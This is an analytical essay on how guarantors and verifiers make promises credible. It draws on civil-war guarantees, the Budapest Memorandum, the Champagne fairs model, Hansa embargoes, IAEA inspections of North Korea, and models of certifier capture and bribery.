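Dwyer (2017) argues in *Window for Peace* that research on guarantees has tended to blur the difference between promising one and providing it. Walter's 2002 book on 72 civil wars, which followed her 1997 article, counted an offer as a guarantee only if the third party delivered on it. That is a sensible way to study what peacekeepers achieve, but it is less helpful to a rebel commander who has to decide whether to disarm when he has only the offer. The book's idea of a guarantee was also much broader than the article's. It included offers to verify a settlement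 as well as offers to enforce it, whereas the article concluded that peacekeeping helps only when backed by a promise to use force.

Dwyer collected the guarantees that third parties gave in civil conflicts between 1989 and 2014 and sorted them by what the guarantor promised to do.

| What the guarantor undertook | States | Regional organisations | United Nations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To monitor and report | 7 | 21 | 19 | 47 |
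| To help carry out the agreement | 1 | 7 | 33 | 41 |
| To enforce the agreement | 10 | 28 | 12 | 50 |
| Total | 18 | 56 | 64 | 138 |

Only 50 of the 138 guarantees involved enforcement. Another 47 covered only monitoring and reporting, so the third parties were really verifiers. Monitoring has a mixed record. The United Nations agreed to monitor and verify demobilisation in Angola in 1991 and in Mozambique in 1992. Angola went back to war, while Mozambique had two decades of peace.

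Dwyer found security guarantees more likely in countries that traded more with the rest of the world and in conflicts that were killing more people each year. This fits Walter's view that a guarantor needs an interest of its own. The odds of a guarantee were about three and a half times as high once the two sides had begun to negotiate, and nearly three times as high once they had signed an agreement. Guarantees were also more likely in ethnic conflicts, where one would expect little trust. Guarantors seem to look for enemies who want to stop fighting but don't trust each other. If so, the distrust makes their cases harder but the existing wish for peace makes them easier, and a comparison of outcomes may still attribute the effect of that wish to the guarantee.

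In the data, military spending did not help to predict which states or regional organisations would give a guarantee, so an offer was not in itself a sign of strength. Dwyer offers a mathematical model as an explanation. A promise of help can get the two sides to negotiate or keep a ceasefire going, and a third party that cares enough about these short-term benefits may promise what it cannot deliver, even though its reputation will suffer later.

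In 1999 the governments fighting in the Democratic Republic of the Congo signed the Lusaka Accord and asked the United Nations to help them carry it out. Members of the Security Council knew that a small mission would not reassure anyone, but the United States could not get domestic support for a larger one, and the Council did not want to do nothing. In 2000 it authorised 500 observers, with about 5,000 troops to protect them, to monitor a ceasefire in a country the size of western Europe. The Council had also waited for the parties to prove that they wanted peace, and by then the peace process had lost much of its momentum. Fighting intensified, and the Congolese government refused to let the mission's armed troops deploy. The observers could not stop the fighting, and in 2013 the Council sent a combat brigade to do so by force.

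United Nations officials told Dwyer that a guarantor's bargaining power is greatest before its troops arrive. Jean-Marie Guéhenno, who ran peacekeeping operations from 2000 to 2008, said that the parties listen while they are still asking for something. Once the mission is on the ground, it becomes an insurance policy for whoever holds power, and the guarantor hesitates to withdraw because that might restart the war. The threat to leave loses its force, so *q* falls even though the guarantor is no weaker.

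### Power-sharing, aid and other substitutes for force

Some guarantors in Walter's successful cases were surprisingly weak. The weaker the guarantor, the more the treaty tended to leave each side able to protect itself, a pattern found in five of the six guaranteed settlements.

| Settlement | What the guarantor provided | What the treaty gave the two sides |
|---|---|---|
| Sudan, 1972 | The Ethiopian emperor's word, with no troops | A southern regional government with its own revenue, and an army command in the south shared equally |
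| Nicaragua, 1989 | 260 unarmed UN peacekeepers and 800 Venezuelan paratroopers | Zones that the rebels could police themselves, while a Sandinista general, Humberto Ortega, stayed on as head of the army |
| Zimbabwe, 1979 | 1,200 Commonwealth soldiers | Majority rule, while the white minority kept a fifth of the seats in the lower house and control of the air force |
| Lebanon, 1958 | About 14,000 American troops | A coalition cabinet of four |
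| Lebanon, 1976 | About 30,000 troops, mostly Syrian | No political terms |

Eight hundred paratroopers could not have defeated the Sandinista army, and the emperor sent no one. Walter nevertheless insists that generous terms are not enough without an outside guarantor, citing Nigeria. The government there offered the Ibo rebels an amnesty, a fair share of federal jobs and police units made up mostly of Ibos, but there was no guarantor, and the Ibos did not believe the offer. It is hard to tell from so few cases whether Sudan's settlement needed the emperor's promise or only the shared army.

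Hartzell and Hoddie (2003), in *Institutionalizing Peace*, put more weight on the terms of the settlement. They studied 38 civil wars that ended through negotiation between 1945 and 1998 and asked whether each settlement divided political office, territory, military command or economic resources between the former enemies. The more of these it divided, the longer peace was likely to last. Power-sharing restores some of the ability to punish violations that a group loses when it disarms. A group that holds half the posts in the new army can still punish the other side for cheating, so *v* does not fall to zero and less enforcement has to come from outside. Power-sharing is only a partial substitute for outside enforcement, however, because the stronger side may later break its promise to share power. Fortna reports that an earlier study by Hartzell, Hoddie and Donald Rothchild found that third-party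 involvement also made peace last considerably longer.

Outside pressure need not be military. Matanock and Lichtenheld (2022), in *How Does International Intervention Work to Secure Peace Settlements After Civil Conflicts?*, examined United Nations peacekeeping missions from 1989 to 2012. They found that military coercion was neither common nor necessary for peace. Renewed conflict was less likely where missions made political, economic or legal benefits conditional on keeping the agreement, whether or not those missions also had authority to use force. This correlation may partly reflect which conflicts received such missions, though it held after controls for observable selection effects.

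This is a serious objection to the idea that a guarantor must be ready to fight, but not to the idea that it needs leverage. The loss of aid when a government cheats is part of *c*, just as a fine is. An outsider without an army may still control money, recognition or trade that the promisor wants.

Even a guarantor with plenty of leverage can make peace less durable by using it too early. Werner and Yuen (2005), in *Making and Keeping Peace*, found that ceasefires in wars between states were more likely to break down when they were reached under pressure from third parties. Outsiders may put the most pressure on the most stubborn enemies, which would explain part of this pattern. Werner and Yuen see war partly as a way of finding out who is stronger. If outsiders stop the fighting before the two sides agree on that, one side may still think it would do better by going back to war, and be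 tempted to do so when the pressure eases. Outside pressure can therefore make a promise credible only for as long as the promisor expects the pressure to last. This resembles what happened in Laos, where, as Walter notes, foreign forces withdrew after the ceasefire of 1973 and fighting soon resumed.

### Cuba, Norway and the ELN negotiators

Colombia's talks with the National Liberation Army (ELN), a guerrilla movement, had guarantors with almost no power over the government. They included Cuba and Norway, and from 2018 the talks took place in Havana. The ELN's negotiators worried that if the talks collapsed, they would be abroad, publicly known and wanted at home. To address this, the two sides and the guarantor countries had signed a protocol in 2016. If the talks broke down, the negotiators would have a safe return to Colombia within a fixed period, and military operations would pause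 while they travelled.

In January 2019 the ELN bombed a police academy in Bogotá and killed more than twenty people. President Iván Duque ended the talks, reactivated the arrest warrants and demanded that Cuba hand the negotiators over. He said that a protocol signed under his predecessor did not bind him. Cuba and Norway replied that they had to respect the protocol, but neither could make Colombia suspend its operations or let the negotiators through.

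Here the promisor was the Colombian government and the beneficiaries were the ELN's negotiators. The government had a great deal to gain, at least politically, by refusing safe passage to the leaders of a group that had just killed many young police cadets. It lost little in its dealings with the ELN, because it did not want to continue them. The guarantors could express disapproval, and a state that ignores an agreement witnessed by several others may find it harder to get the next one signed. These pressures were not enough in 2019. The theory is right about safe return, because guarantors without leverage could not make the government keep its word.

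But the negotiators were not arrested, because they were in Cuba and Cuba refused to extradite them. Cuba had no leverage over Colombia, but it had control of the people Colombia wanted and could protect them by doing nothing. Keeping its word harmed Cuba. The United States gave the refusal as one of its reasons for putting Cuba back on its list of state sponsors of terrorism in January 2021. The negotiators remained in Cuba until 2022, when Colombia's new president, Gustavo Petro, suspended the warrants and reopened the talks.

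Anyone relying on such a guarantor should therefore ask which parts of the promise it can keep alone. Without Colombia's cooperation, Cuba could shelter the negotiators but could not give them safe passage home. Norway could do even less, because the negotiators were not on its territory.

### Ukraine and the Budapest Memorandum

When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine inherited one of the world's largest nuclear arsenals, although Moscow kept control of the launch codes. Ukraine agreed to give up the weapons, and on 5 December 1994 Russia, the United States and Britain signed the Budapest Memorandum. All three promised to respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders and not to use force or economic coercion against it. They also promised to seek United Nations Security Council action if anyone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons, and to consult one another if questions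 arose about these commitments.

None of this obliged the United States or Britain to defend Ukraine. American negotiators had chosen the English word "assurances" rather than "guarantees" to avoid such a duty. The Security Council was unlikely to enforce anything against Russia, which has a veto there. The arrangement was very weak by Walter's standards, because the two Western powers had the strength to punish Russia but had promised no punishment and stationed no soldiers. Ukraine, meanwhile, had taken a step it could not easily reverse, much like an army that hands in its weapons.

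Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022. In 2014 Ukraine asked for the consultations the memorandum provided for, but Russia's foreign minister did not attend. The United States and Britain imposed sanctions, and after 2022 they sent large amounts of weapons. This was far more than they had promised, but it came too late to deter the invasion. A guarantor that punishes a promisor without saying in advance that it will do so has given the promisor no reason to keep its word.

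In the talks of spring 2022, Ukraine sought a treaty under which several powers, including Russia, would come to its aid if it were attacked again. Russia wanted the guarantors to act only if all of them agreed. It could then have vetoed any response to its own attack, so *q* would have been zero.

The plans of 2025 and 2026 are closer to what Walter's theory recommends. In September 2025 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, announced that 26 countries had committed to contribute to a force for Ukraine, on land, at sea or in the air, after a ceasefire. President Trump offered American support but ruled out ground troops. On 6 January 2026, in Paris, Britain, France and Ukraine signed a declaration of intent to deploy such a force. The wider coalition also proposed an American-led system to monitor the ceasefire, long-term support for Ukraine's army and binding commitments to help if Russia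 attacked again.

Each of these would strengthen a different part of the deterrent. Monitoring raises *p*. European soldiers would be too few to stop a Russian invasion, but killing them would draw their governments in, which raises *q*. American power would supply much of *c*. Unlike a rebel group, Ukraine would not have to disarm. The plan that European leaders endorsed in December 2025 would leave it a peacetime army of 800,000, so it could inflict losses on an invading Russian army even if no guarantor fought. *Interstate Peacekeeping*, a companion to Fortna's work on civil wars, also offers some encouragement. It found that peace between states lasts longer when peacekeepers are present, though few of those peacekeepers had to deter a nuclear power.

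It is still unclear whether the guarantors would act. European governments have a strong interest in acting, because a Russian victory would bring the threat closer to them. The American interest is less certain. In December 2025 President Zelensky said Washington had offered guarantees for 15 years and he had asked for as many as 50. The request makes sense, because Russia could wait for a guarantee to expire. In late January 2026 he said the American document was ready to sign, after which the US Congress and the Ukrainian parliament would have to ratify it.

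At that point none of the new guarantees was in force. The troops were to arrive only after a ceasefire, and Russia had said it would treat any Western soldiers in Ukraine as legitimate targets. This gives Russia some control over whether the guarantee begins. As long as it prefers war to a peace protected by foreign troops, it can keep them out by continuing to fight.

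## Verifiers who can only inform

About a third of the guarantees that Dwyer counted committed the third party only to monitor and report. Such a verifier cannot punish the promisor for a breach, but its reports can still make a difference. The best-known counterexample to the claim that a third party without leverage adds nothing is a model of medieval trade. Its merchants never meet the same partner twice, yet they deal honestly because of a judge who cannot seize goods or imprison anyone.

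Milgrom, North and Weingast wrote *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (1990) with the fairs of Champagne in mind. These fairs, in north-eastern France, were the centre of western Europe's international trade from the late twelfth century to the mid-thirteenth. Merchants brought samples and often promised to deliver goods of the same quality later. A buyer might discover that the cloth was poor only after the seller had gone home to a distant town, out of reach of the fair's officials.

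### A judge with a list

Each deal in the model is a prisoner's dilemma. If both merchants are honest, each earns 1. A merchant who cheats an honest partner earns more than 1, and the partner makes a loss. If both cheat, which amounts to not trading, neither earns anything. Since no two merchants deal with each other twice, *v* is zero.

If every merchant knew what all the others had done, a cheat's next partner would refuse to deal honestly with him. Milgrom and colleagues prove that this prospect can keep everyone honest if merchants trade often enough. But a merchant from Genoa can hardly know how a man from Ghent treated a man from Cologne. If merchants know only about their own past deals, a cheat's next partner treats him like anybody else, so everyone cheats at every opportunity and trade collapses.

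Now suppose that a judge keeps a list of merchants who have failed to pay damages. Every deal follows the same steps:

1. Each merchant may pay the judge a fee to find out whether the other is on the list. Both learn who has asked and what the judge answered.
2. They make their deal, and each is honest or cheats.
3. A merchant whose partner cheated him may complain to the judge. Complaining costs him something, and the judge hears him only if he paid the fee beforehand.
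4. If the complaint is justified, the judge awards damages. The basic model assumes that he is honest and never makes a mistake, leaving aside the possibility of bribes.
5. The cheat either pays the damages or refuses. Nobody can force him to pay.
6. If he refuses, the judge puts him on the list permanently.

Two merchants deal honestly with each other if both have consulted the judge and found the other's record clean, and nobody trades with a merchant who has an unpaid judgment on record. He would cheat anyone who did, because he has no honest business left to lose and a second unpaid judgment would do him no more harm than the first. The others therefore lose nothing by shunning him, and each does so out of self-interest, without anyone having to organise a boycott.

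### What the damages have to be

The paper's most demanding example shows how closely the amounts must be balanced. A cheat earns 7, while an honest merchant earns 1. The judge's fee is a third, and making a complaint costs 3. Half of what a cheat pays in damages is lost before it reaches the victim, as might happen if he had to sell land or ships in a hurry. Each merchant values a future deal at 90 per cent of the one before it, so all his future deals together are worth nine deals today.

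Cheating brings in 6 more than honesty does, so the damages must cost the cheat at least 6. Otherwise he could pay them and still gain by cheating. The victim then receives half of the 6, which just covers the 3 he spent on complaining. If he expected less, he would not complain, and the judge would never learn of the fraud.

But the judge cannot set the damages too high either. A cheat pays them only to stay off the list, which is worth 6 to him: nine future deals, each earning 2/3 after the fee of 1/3. If the damages cost him 7, he would leave without paying, and victims who knew this would stop complaining. The damages must therefore cost him exactly 6. A lower fee or more frequent trade would give the judge a range of damages to choose from.

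In general, let *F* be the fee, *a* what a cheat earns, and *δ* the weight a merchant gives to the next deal compared with the present one (0.9 in the example). Let *D* be what the damages cost the cheat, and *E* the lowest value of *D* at which the victim recovers the cost of complaining. The system works if

(1 − *F*) × *δ* / (1 − *δ*) ≥ *D* ≥ the larger of *a* − 1 and *E*

The value of the merchant's future trade limits what any judge who cannot use force can collect. If a single fraud brings in more than that trade is worth, no award will deter it.

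### Why merchants keep paying to consult the list

When the system works, the list of cheats is empty, so a merchant who pays to check it gets the same answer every time. He might prefer to save the fee and rely on other merchants' checks to deter cheats, since his future partners would not know that he hadn't checked. But if every merchant did this, being on the list would not hurt a cheat.

The judge prevents this by refusing to hear complaints from anyone who did not consult him first. A merchant who skips the fee has no protection, and his partner, knowing this, cheats him. The merchant saves the fee of a third but loses a deal worth 1. As Milgrom and colleagues explain, the judge has bundled something the community needs with something each merchant wants. When nobody cheats, the fee is also the system's only running cost, because there are no complaints to pay for and no damages to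 collect.

Many modern verifiers work in settings where customers lose no legal rights by ignoring their reports. If an inspector posts free public reports on builders, for example, a customer can hire a builder without reading them and still keep the right to sue. The builder then has less to fear from a bad report than if customers had to check first.

### The leverage of those who listen

The judge himself imposes no cost on a cheat. The merchants who would otherwise have traded with the cheat do, so their leverage takes the place of the judge's in the inequality:

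*v* + *p* × (the combined leverage of those who hear) ≥ *g*

For the builder, *g* is 10 and *v* is 4. Suppose an inspector has an 80 per cent chance of proving that he broke his promise, and five other buyers read the inspector's reports. Each is certain to withdraw trade worth 1.5 to the builder if the inspector reports a breach. Their combined leverage is 7.5, so he can expect to lose 4 + 0.8 × 7.5 = 10 by breaking his promise, which is just enough to make him do the work.

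If one of the five doesn't read the report, the expected loss falls to 8.8 and the builder walks away. The same happens if all five read it but each is only 90 per cent likely to act, which gives 9.4. The inspector is the same in both cases. A verifier can do without leverage only if someone who reads its report has it. Whether a published report will restrain a builder, or an AI company, therefore depends on who will read it and what they will do.

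### What happened at the real fairs

In the model, a judge without force can keep merchants honest, but it is doubtful that any judge at Champagne did so without force. Milgrom and colleagues themselves point out that merchants did not have to consult anyone before a deal. The fairs controlled entry, so a merchant could presume that anyone he met there had no unsettled judgments. The authorities also jailed merchants they caught cheating, which gave them leverage over anyone still at the fair.

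Historians have objected more strongly. In *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, Edwards and Ogilvie (2012) re-examined the evidence and found that public institutions, not private judges, enforced contracts at the fairs. A discussion on the blog Naked Capitalism (2015) mentions that each fair had its own public law court. If Edwards and Ogilvie are right, the fairs' success is not evidence that information alone can support trade on such a scale.

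This leaves the model's logic intact. It also fits Milgrom and colleagues' observation that states eventually took over enforcement. A court that can seize a debtor's goods spares merchants the cost of checking every partner. In their view, honest trade was already possible without the state, and the state's great contribution was to make it cheaper.

### When every listener gains by dealing with the offender

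The merchants in the model lose nothing by shunning a cheat, because he would cheat them too. But if the offender can be relied on to treat everyone else well, each person who hears of the offence has a reason to condemn it but keep trading with him.

*Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement* (Greif, Milgrom and Weingast, 1994) studies this problem between medieval rulers and foreign merchants. A ruler promised to protect merchants who came to his town. Once they arrived with their goods, he could rob them, or save money by letting his subjects do it. In Boston, England, in or shortly before 1241, a Fleming accused an English trader of not repaying a loan. A crowd of English merchants dragged the accuser and five other Flemings out of their lodgings, beat them and put them in the stocks, and robbed the rest. Edward I admitted in 1283 that lack of protection was keeping foreign merchants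 away from his kingdom.

Greif and colleagues show why the fear of losing trade may fail to restrain a ruler just when trade is flourishing. Suppose that 1,000 merchants each bring £1,000 of trade to a town every year. The ruler takes 20 per cent in tax and spends 10 per cent on protection, which leaves him 10 per cent. If he fails to protect one merchant, he saves £100, and that merchant never comes back.

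But the town is crowded, and the merchants who remain take over almost all the business of the few who leave. If the yearly trade lost, in pounds, is the square of the number who leave, one departure costs the town £1 of trade a year and ten cost it £100. If the ruler values his future income at nine times a year's revenue, losing one merchant costs him 90 pence in all. That is less than the £100 he saves by cheating, so he cheats.

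Spreading the news a little further does not help. If nine other merchants hear of the abuse and also stay away, the ruler loses £90, which is still less than he saved. The result is general in the original model, where each merchant is vanishingly small. *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*, a later version of the analysis, proves that if the number of people who hear of an abuse is only proportional to the number of victims, the ruler can always gain by cheating a few people at the margin.

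The ruler would lose £900,000 if all 1,000 merchants left, while even cheating all of them would save him only £100,000. A guild that could announce an embargo to every merchant would therefore seem to solve the problem, because the ruler would have to weigh the average value of a merchant rather than the value of the last one to arrive.

But the merchants also have to obey the announcement. As they leave, those who remain become more valuable to the ruler. Once 59 have gone, losing one more would cost the town £119 of trade a year, worth about £107 to the ruler over time, while protecting that merchant costs about £106. From then on, the ruler has good reason to protect each remaining merchant for the sake of that merchant's trade alone. The merchant knows this, and may even get a discount. If the other 941 stay for this reason, the embargo costs the ruler only about £3,100, and the ruler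 can gain by robbing 32 or more merchants at once.

These 941 merchants have heard of the crime and believe the report, and each may wish that someone would punish the ruler. But each also sees that if he left, he would lose a good market and make almost no difference to anyone else.

The builder can exploit the same weakness. Suppose he does small jobs reliably for the five other buyers, who would prefer to keep him. After a bad report he offers each a discount of 0.5, and they all stay. The report costs him 2.5 instead of 7.5, so his expected loss from cheating the homeowner is 4 + 0.8 × 2.5, or 6. He cheats her, even though the inspector is as good as before and the same five people read the report.

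### How the guilds made a boycott hold

Merchant guilds dealt with this by punishing members who ignored an embargo abroad. A guild usually had exclusive trading privileges in its home town, and an offender could lose his share of them. A merchant's profits at home thus served as security that he would join a boycott elsewhere. Under Flemish regulations of 1240, a merchant who defied the guild's decisions could no longer lodge or eat with the others, or sell or ship his cloth with theirs.

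The German merchants in Bruges took decades to reach this point. In 1280 they and most of the town's other foreign merchants moved to nearby Aardenburg to protest against constant abuses. After two years of negotiation, Bruges promised to treat them better and they returned. It kept its word to the well-organised Italians and Spaniards but went on mistreating the Germans. The Germans' local association, or *Kontor*, included only those who were in Bruges at the time and had no power over merchants in the German towns, who could have taken over the trade during an embargo.

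In 1284 several German towns stopped selling grain to Norway after Norwegians had plundered a German ship. They posted ships in the Danish straits to catch smugglers, and when Bremen refused to take part they excluded its merchants from every *Kontor*. The embargo caused a famine, and Norway gave in. By 1307 the Germans could boycott Bruges on their own, and after two years the town agreed to respect their rights. In the 1350s Bruges would not compensate them for losses they had suffered in Flanders from the war between England and France, so in 1358 their league of towns, the Hansa, imposed another embargo and threatened to permanently exclude any town or merchant that disobeyed. Bruges offered Cologne special privileges to break the embargo. Cologne refused, and in 1360 Bruges came to terms.

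This sequence supports the model fairly well, because Bruges treated foreigners differently depending on how well they could stay united, and its treatment of the Germans changed when their organisation did. But the evidence is only a handful of episodes, and Greif and colleagues chose the model with such episodes in mind. Guilds also wanted high prices and special privileges, and the Hansa later used its strength to crush competitors.

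Collective action did not always succeed either. In 1340 the ruler of Tabriz, in Persia, confiscated the goods of Genoese merchants, and Genoa imposed an embargo. Four years later he promised to compensate the merchants and protect them in future. The embargo had given him a reason to make that promise but not to keep it, and when the merchants flocked back, they were robbed again and many were killed.

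Scholars also disagree about how much discipline a boycott needs. In *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade* (2011), von der Fehr and Harbord changed the guilds' strategies in the model to fit their reading of the historical evidence. They concluded that guilds had to be able to restrict their membership, but did not need to punish members who broke an embargo. Both versions of the model still require an organisation that limits what individual merchants do, so neither supports relying on a verifier who only publishes his findings and hopes that thousands of strangers will each act on them.

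Rulers often welcomed these organisations, and granted foreign merchants the right to hold assemblies and elect their own consuls. They did this even though it helped potential opponents organise, because merchants could safely trust a ruler whom they could punish as a group. The builder is willing to accept a fine for the same reason.

### North Korea's undeclared plutonium

When North Korea joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons in 1985, it promised not to build nuclear weapons and to accept inspections. The promise benefited the treaty's other members, above all South Korea and Japan. The verifier was the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Its statute requires its board to report breaches to the United Nations Security Council, but the agency itself can do little to a government beyond withdrawing technical help.

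The IAEA began inspections in North Korea in May 1992. North Korea showed the agency less than 100 grams of plutonium and declared that it had separated all of it in a single operation in 1990. Plutonium and waste from one operation should match each other and the history of the reactor fuel they came from. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) describes how inspectors found, from July 1992, that none of these matched. North Korea had separated plutonium more than once, so it probably had more than it had declared, but the agency could not tell whether the undeclared amount was grams or kilograms.

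American satellite images then revealed two buildings that looked like stores for nuclear waste. *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (Fischer, 1997) describes how North Korea had tried to disguise them with trees and other camouflage. Samples from the buildings might have settled how much plutonium there was. In September 1992 North Korea let agency officials look briefly at the visible part of one building. It then said both sites were military, and refused to let the officials see the level below ground, take samples or visit the second building. When the agency formally demanded a special inspection in February 1993, North Korea gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

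The agency's board reported the breach on 1 April. Six weeks later the Security Council voted 13 to none to "invite" North Korea to comply, with China and Pakistan abstaining.

The later history, most of it in the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*, makes it possible to distinguish two kinds of failure. In a failure of detection, *p* is too low because nobody can prove the breach. In a failure of response, the breach can be proven, but those who could punish the promisor do too little.

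| When | What North Korea did | How others found out | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Understated its plutonium | Inspectors analysed samples | The Security Council invited it to comply |
| May 1994 | Unloaded its reactor in a way that destroyed evidence of past use | Inspectors knew at once | The IAEA suspended most technical aid, and the United States proposed sanctions and then negotiated |
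| By 2002 | Began a secret programme to enrich uranium, according to the United States | The United States announced it | An international consortium stopped its oil deliveries |
| December 2002 | Cut the agency's seals, disabled its cameras and expelled its inspectors | It acted openly | The Security Council expressed "concern" the following April |
| October 2006 | Tested a nuclear weapon | It announced the test | The Security Council imposed sanctions within five days |

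The secret enrichment programme is the clearest failure of detection. Inspectors were at the Yongbyon nuclear complex continuously from 1994, but their job was to watch plants that North Korea had agreed to freeze, and in practice they had no general right to search the country. The destruction of evidence in 1994 also permanently prevented the agency from confirming how much plutonium North Korea made in the early years of its nuclear programme.

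North Korea broke the seals in full view in December 2002, so detection was certain (*p* = 1) and better inspection could not have helped. The Security Council still took more than three months to express its concern, and it imposed no sanctions until North Korea had exploded a bomb. Detection was also good enough in 1993. The Council knew that North Korea had made a false declaration and was hiding two sites, and it is not obvious that more proof would have changed its vote.

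The response was weak partly because punishing North Korea was dangerous. It had warned in 1994 that sanctions would mean war, and South Korea and Japan would have been the first to suffer. Like the villager who hesitates to fine a neighbour, states may have a penalty available and still be afraid to use it. North Korea may also have wanted nuclear weapons so badly that no penalty short of war would have stopped it. In that case the cause was *g*, and even a determined Security Council would have failed.

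The International Atomic Energy Agency imposed its own small penalty on North Korea in June 1994 by suspending aid. This achieved nothing, and North Korea resigned its membership in the agency three days later. A verifier can also lose access by reporting what it finds if the promisor controls entry to the site. When the agency made its first formal demand for a special inspection, North Korea threatened to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the inspection did not take place. A verifier in this position may be tempted to withhold its findings to keep its access.

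The inspectors were most useful between 1994 and 2002, when the United States attached consequences to their findings. North Korea wanted a deal with Washington, and it agreed to freeze its plutonium plants in return for heavy oil and two power reactors costing about $4 billion. It would lose both if it broke the freeze. The agency watched the plants, and they stayed shut for eight years. We would expect this from the inequality, since the inspectors supplied *p* and the American offer gave North Korea something to lose if it was caught. But the agreement also weakened detection elsewhere, because it delayed a proper inspection of the two suspect buildings for at least five years.

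North Korea let inspectors return in 2007 to confirm that it had closed five plants, and expelled them again in 2009. Since then the agency has relied on satellite images and published material, which have still revealed a great deal. In September 2026 it reported a new building at Yongbyon with room for up to 28 cascades, the linked groups of centrifuges that enrich uranium, according to The Korea Times' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* (2026). In November its head, Rafael Grossi, told the board that an older enrichment plant there had been extended again since mid-September, as reported in The Straits Times' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026).

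The sanctions imposed after North Korea's 2006 nuclear test depend on governments to enforce them, and, as with a medieval embargo, each government may gain by making an exception. In March 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel of experts that had reported violations since 2009. American and South Korean officials said Russia was by then firing North Korean shells and missiles at Ukraine.

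## Whether the verifier reports honestly

The judge with the list of cheats could keep medieval merchants honest partly because the model assumed that he never lied. Real verifiers often depend on the people they check. A builder may choose the inspector who visits his site, pay him, and hire someone else after a bad report. The inspector then has no leverage to punish the builder for breaking a promise, and he risks losing work if he reports it.

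Economists call a verifier captured when its reports serve the party it is supposed to check. Capture lowers *p*, the chance of proof. If the inspector whose reports reached five other buyers withholds half of his findings, *p* falls from 0.8 to 0.4. The builder's expected loss then falls from 10 to 7, making cheating profitable again.

### What independence consists of

A promisor can control a verifier in at least five ways, and the fewer of these powers the promisor has, the more independent the verifier is.

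| Power | How a promisor can use it |
|---|---|
| Selection | Choose a verifier known to be lenient |
| Payment | Pay more for a good report, or too little for a proper check |
| Access | Keep the verifier away from the evidence |
| Publication | Suppress or edit the findings |
| Dismissal | End the work after a bad report |

One of these powers may be enough. North Korea controlled access to Yongbyon and twice expelled the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors, though it could not edit their reports.

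A verifier is independent if the promisor cannot reward or punish it, and impartial if it has no preference about the answer. An inspector who doesn't care whether the builder has cheated is impartial, but he isn't independent if he needs the builder's next job. A rival builder with nothing to fear from the first is independent, though he is partial because he would love to find rotten battens. Choosing an inspector of good character therefore doesn't remove his dependence on the builder who pays him.

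### An honest certificate that reveals little

Even a verifier that never lies may prefer to tell people very little. Suppose someone is selling a used van that is equally likely to be worth any amount from nothing to $20,000. Only the seller knows its value, so buyers will pay the average, $10,000. The town's only mechanic can find out the exact value. He charges $9,900 to certify any van that runs at all.

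If buyers assume that a van without a certificate is scrap, its owner gets nothing for it. With a certificate he gets $10,000 and keeps $100 after paying the mechanic's $9,900 fee, so every owner of a running van buys one. Because they all have certificates, buyers still can't tell a good van from a bad one, and they still pay $10,000. The mechanic gets nearly the whole price of each van for certificates that are true but give buyers almost no information.

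*Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) shows that in a class of markets, a certifier without competitors does best by revealing only whether quality passes some minimal standard, and can still take a large share of the gains. If the mechanic announced each van's exact value instead, owners of poor vans would not pay him, and he could earn at most $2,500 per van on average. Competition can lead to full disclosure, because the owner of an excellent van would rather go to a mechanic who will prove how good it is.

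According to *Coarse Grades*, a paper on why certifiers report so little, certifiers that issue pass/fail labels, such as Underwriters Laboratories, typically keep the exact test results confidential. Companies have some say in how much a voluntary label reveals because they can decline it. For example, the American government's voluntary Energy Star label shows only that an appliance has met a standard for low energy use, while the mandatory EnergyGuide label gives the expected energy cost.

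However, a vague report does not prove that the certifier has been captured. Pollrich and Wagner, in *Informational opacity and honest certification*, argue that a certifier may be harder to corrupt if it reveals less precise information, because this limits the bribes that sellers can offer. The owner of a scrap van would pay a great deal for a certificate valuing it at $20,000, but less for one marked only "pass". Albano and Lizzeri (2001), in *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, find that a certifier gives sellers more reason to provide good quality, though quality remains lower than it would be if buyers could see it for themselves.

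### Future fees against a single bribe

Lizzeri's certifier can choose to disclose little but cannot lie. *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture* (Strausz 2004) examines when a certifier that can lie will refuse to. In the model, a new seller arrives in every period, and the certifier offers to announce the exact quality of the seller's product. Buyers discover the true quality after paying. They trust the certifier until they catch one false report, and never trust it again after that.

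Suppose the mechanic charges $5,000 for an exact valuation and that inspecting a van costs him nothing. Owners of vans worth more than $10,000 buy a valuation. The others sell without one for $5,000, the average value of their vans. An owner whose van is worth exactly $10,000 nets $5,000 either way. Half of the owners pay the fee, so the mechanic earns an average of $2,500 per van.

The owner of a worthless van asks the mechanic to certify that it is worth $20,000. The false certificate would bring the owner $15,000 more than he could get without one, so he will pay a bribe of at most $15,000. The mechanic loses no fee today by accepting, since this owner would not have bought an honest valuation, but he loses every later fee. If the mechanic values each period's income at 90 per cent of the previous period's, his future fees are worth nine periods' earnings, or $22,500, so he refuses the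 bribe.

Let *R* be the certifier's average honest profit per period and *B* the largest bribe, with *δ* again the weight on the next period. Let *λ* be the fraction of the bribe that the certifier actually enjoys. This is 1 for cash, and lower if the seller has to disguise the bribe, for example as an overpriced contract for other work. Strausz's condition for honesty is then

*R* × *δ* / (1 − *δ*) ≥ *λB*

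| Situation | Future honest fees | What the largest bribe is worth to the mechanic | Does he stay honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mechanic, *δ* = 0.9, cash bribe | $22,500 | $15,000 | Yes |
| One mechanic, *δ* = 0.8, cash bribe | $10,000 | $15,000 | No |
| Two mechanics share the trade, *δ* = 0.9, cash bribe | $11,250 | $15,000 | No |
| Two mechanics share the trade, *δ* = 0.9, disguised bribe loses half its value | $11,250 | $7,500 | Yes |

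Competition makes bribery more tempting here because each mechanic has less future trade to lose, while the bribe stays the same size. Strausz concludes that honest certification tends towards monopoly. Lizzeri's model gives a good reason to want competition, which encourages certifiers to disclose what they know, but the model assumes that they are bound to tell the truth.

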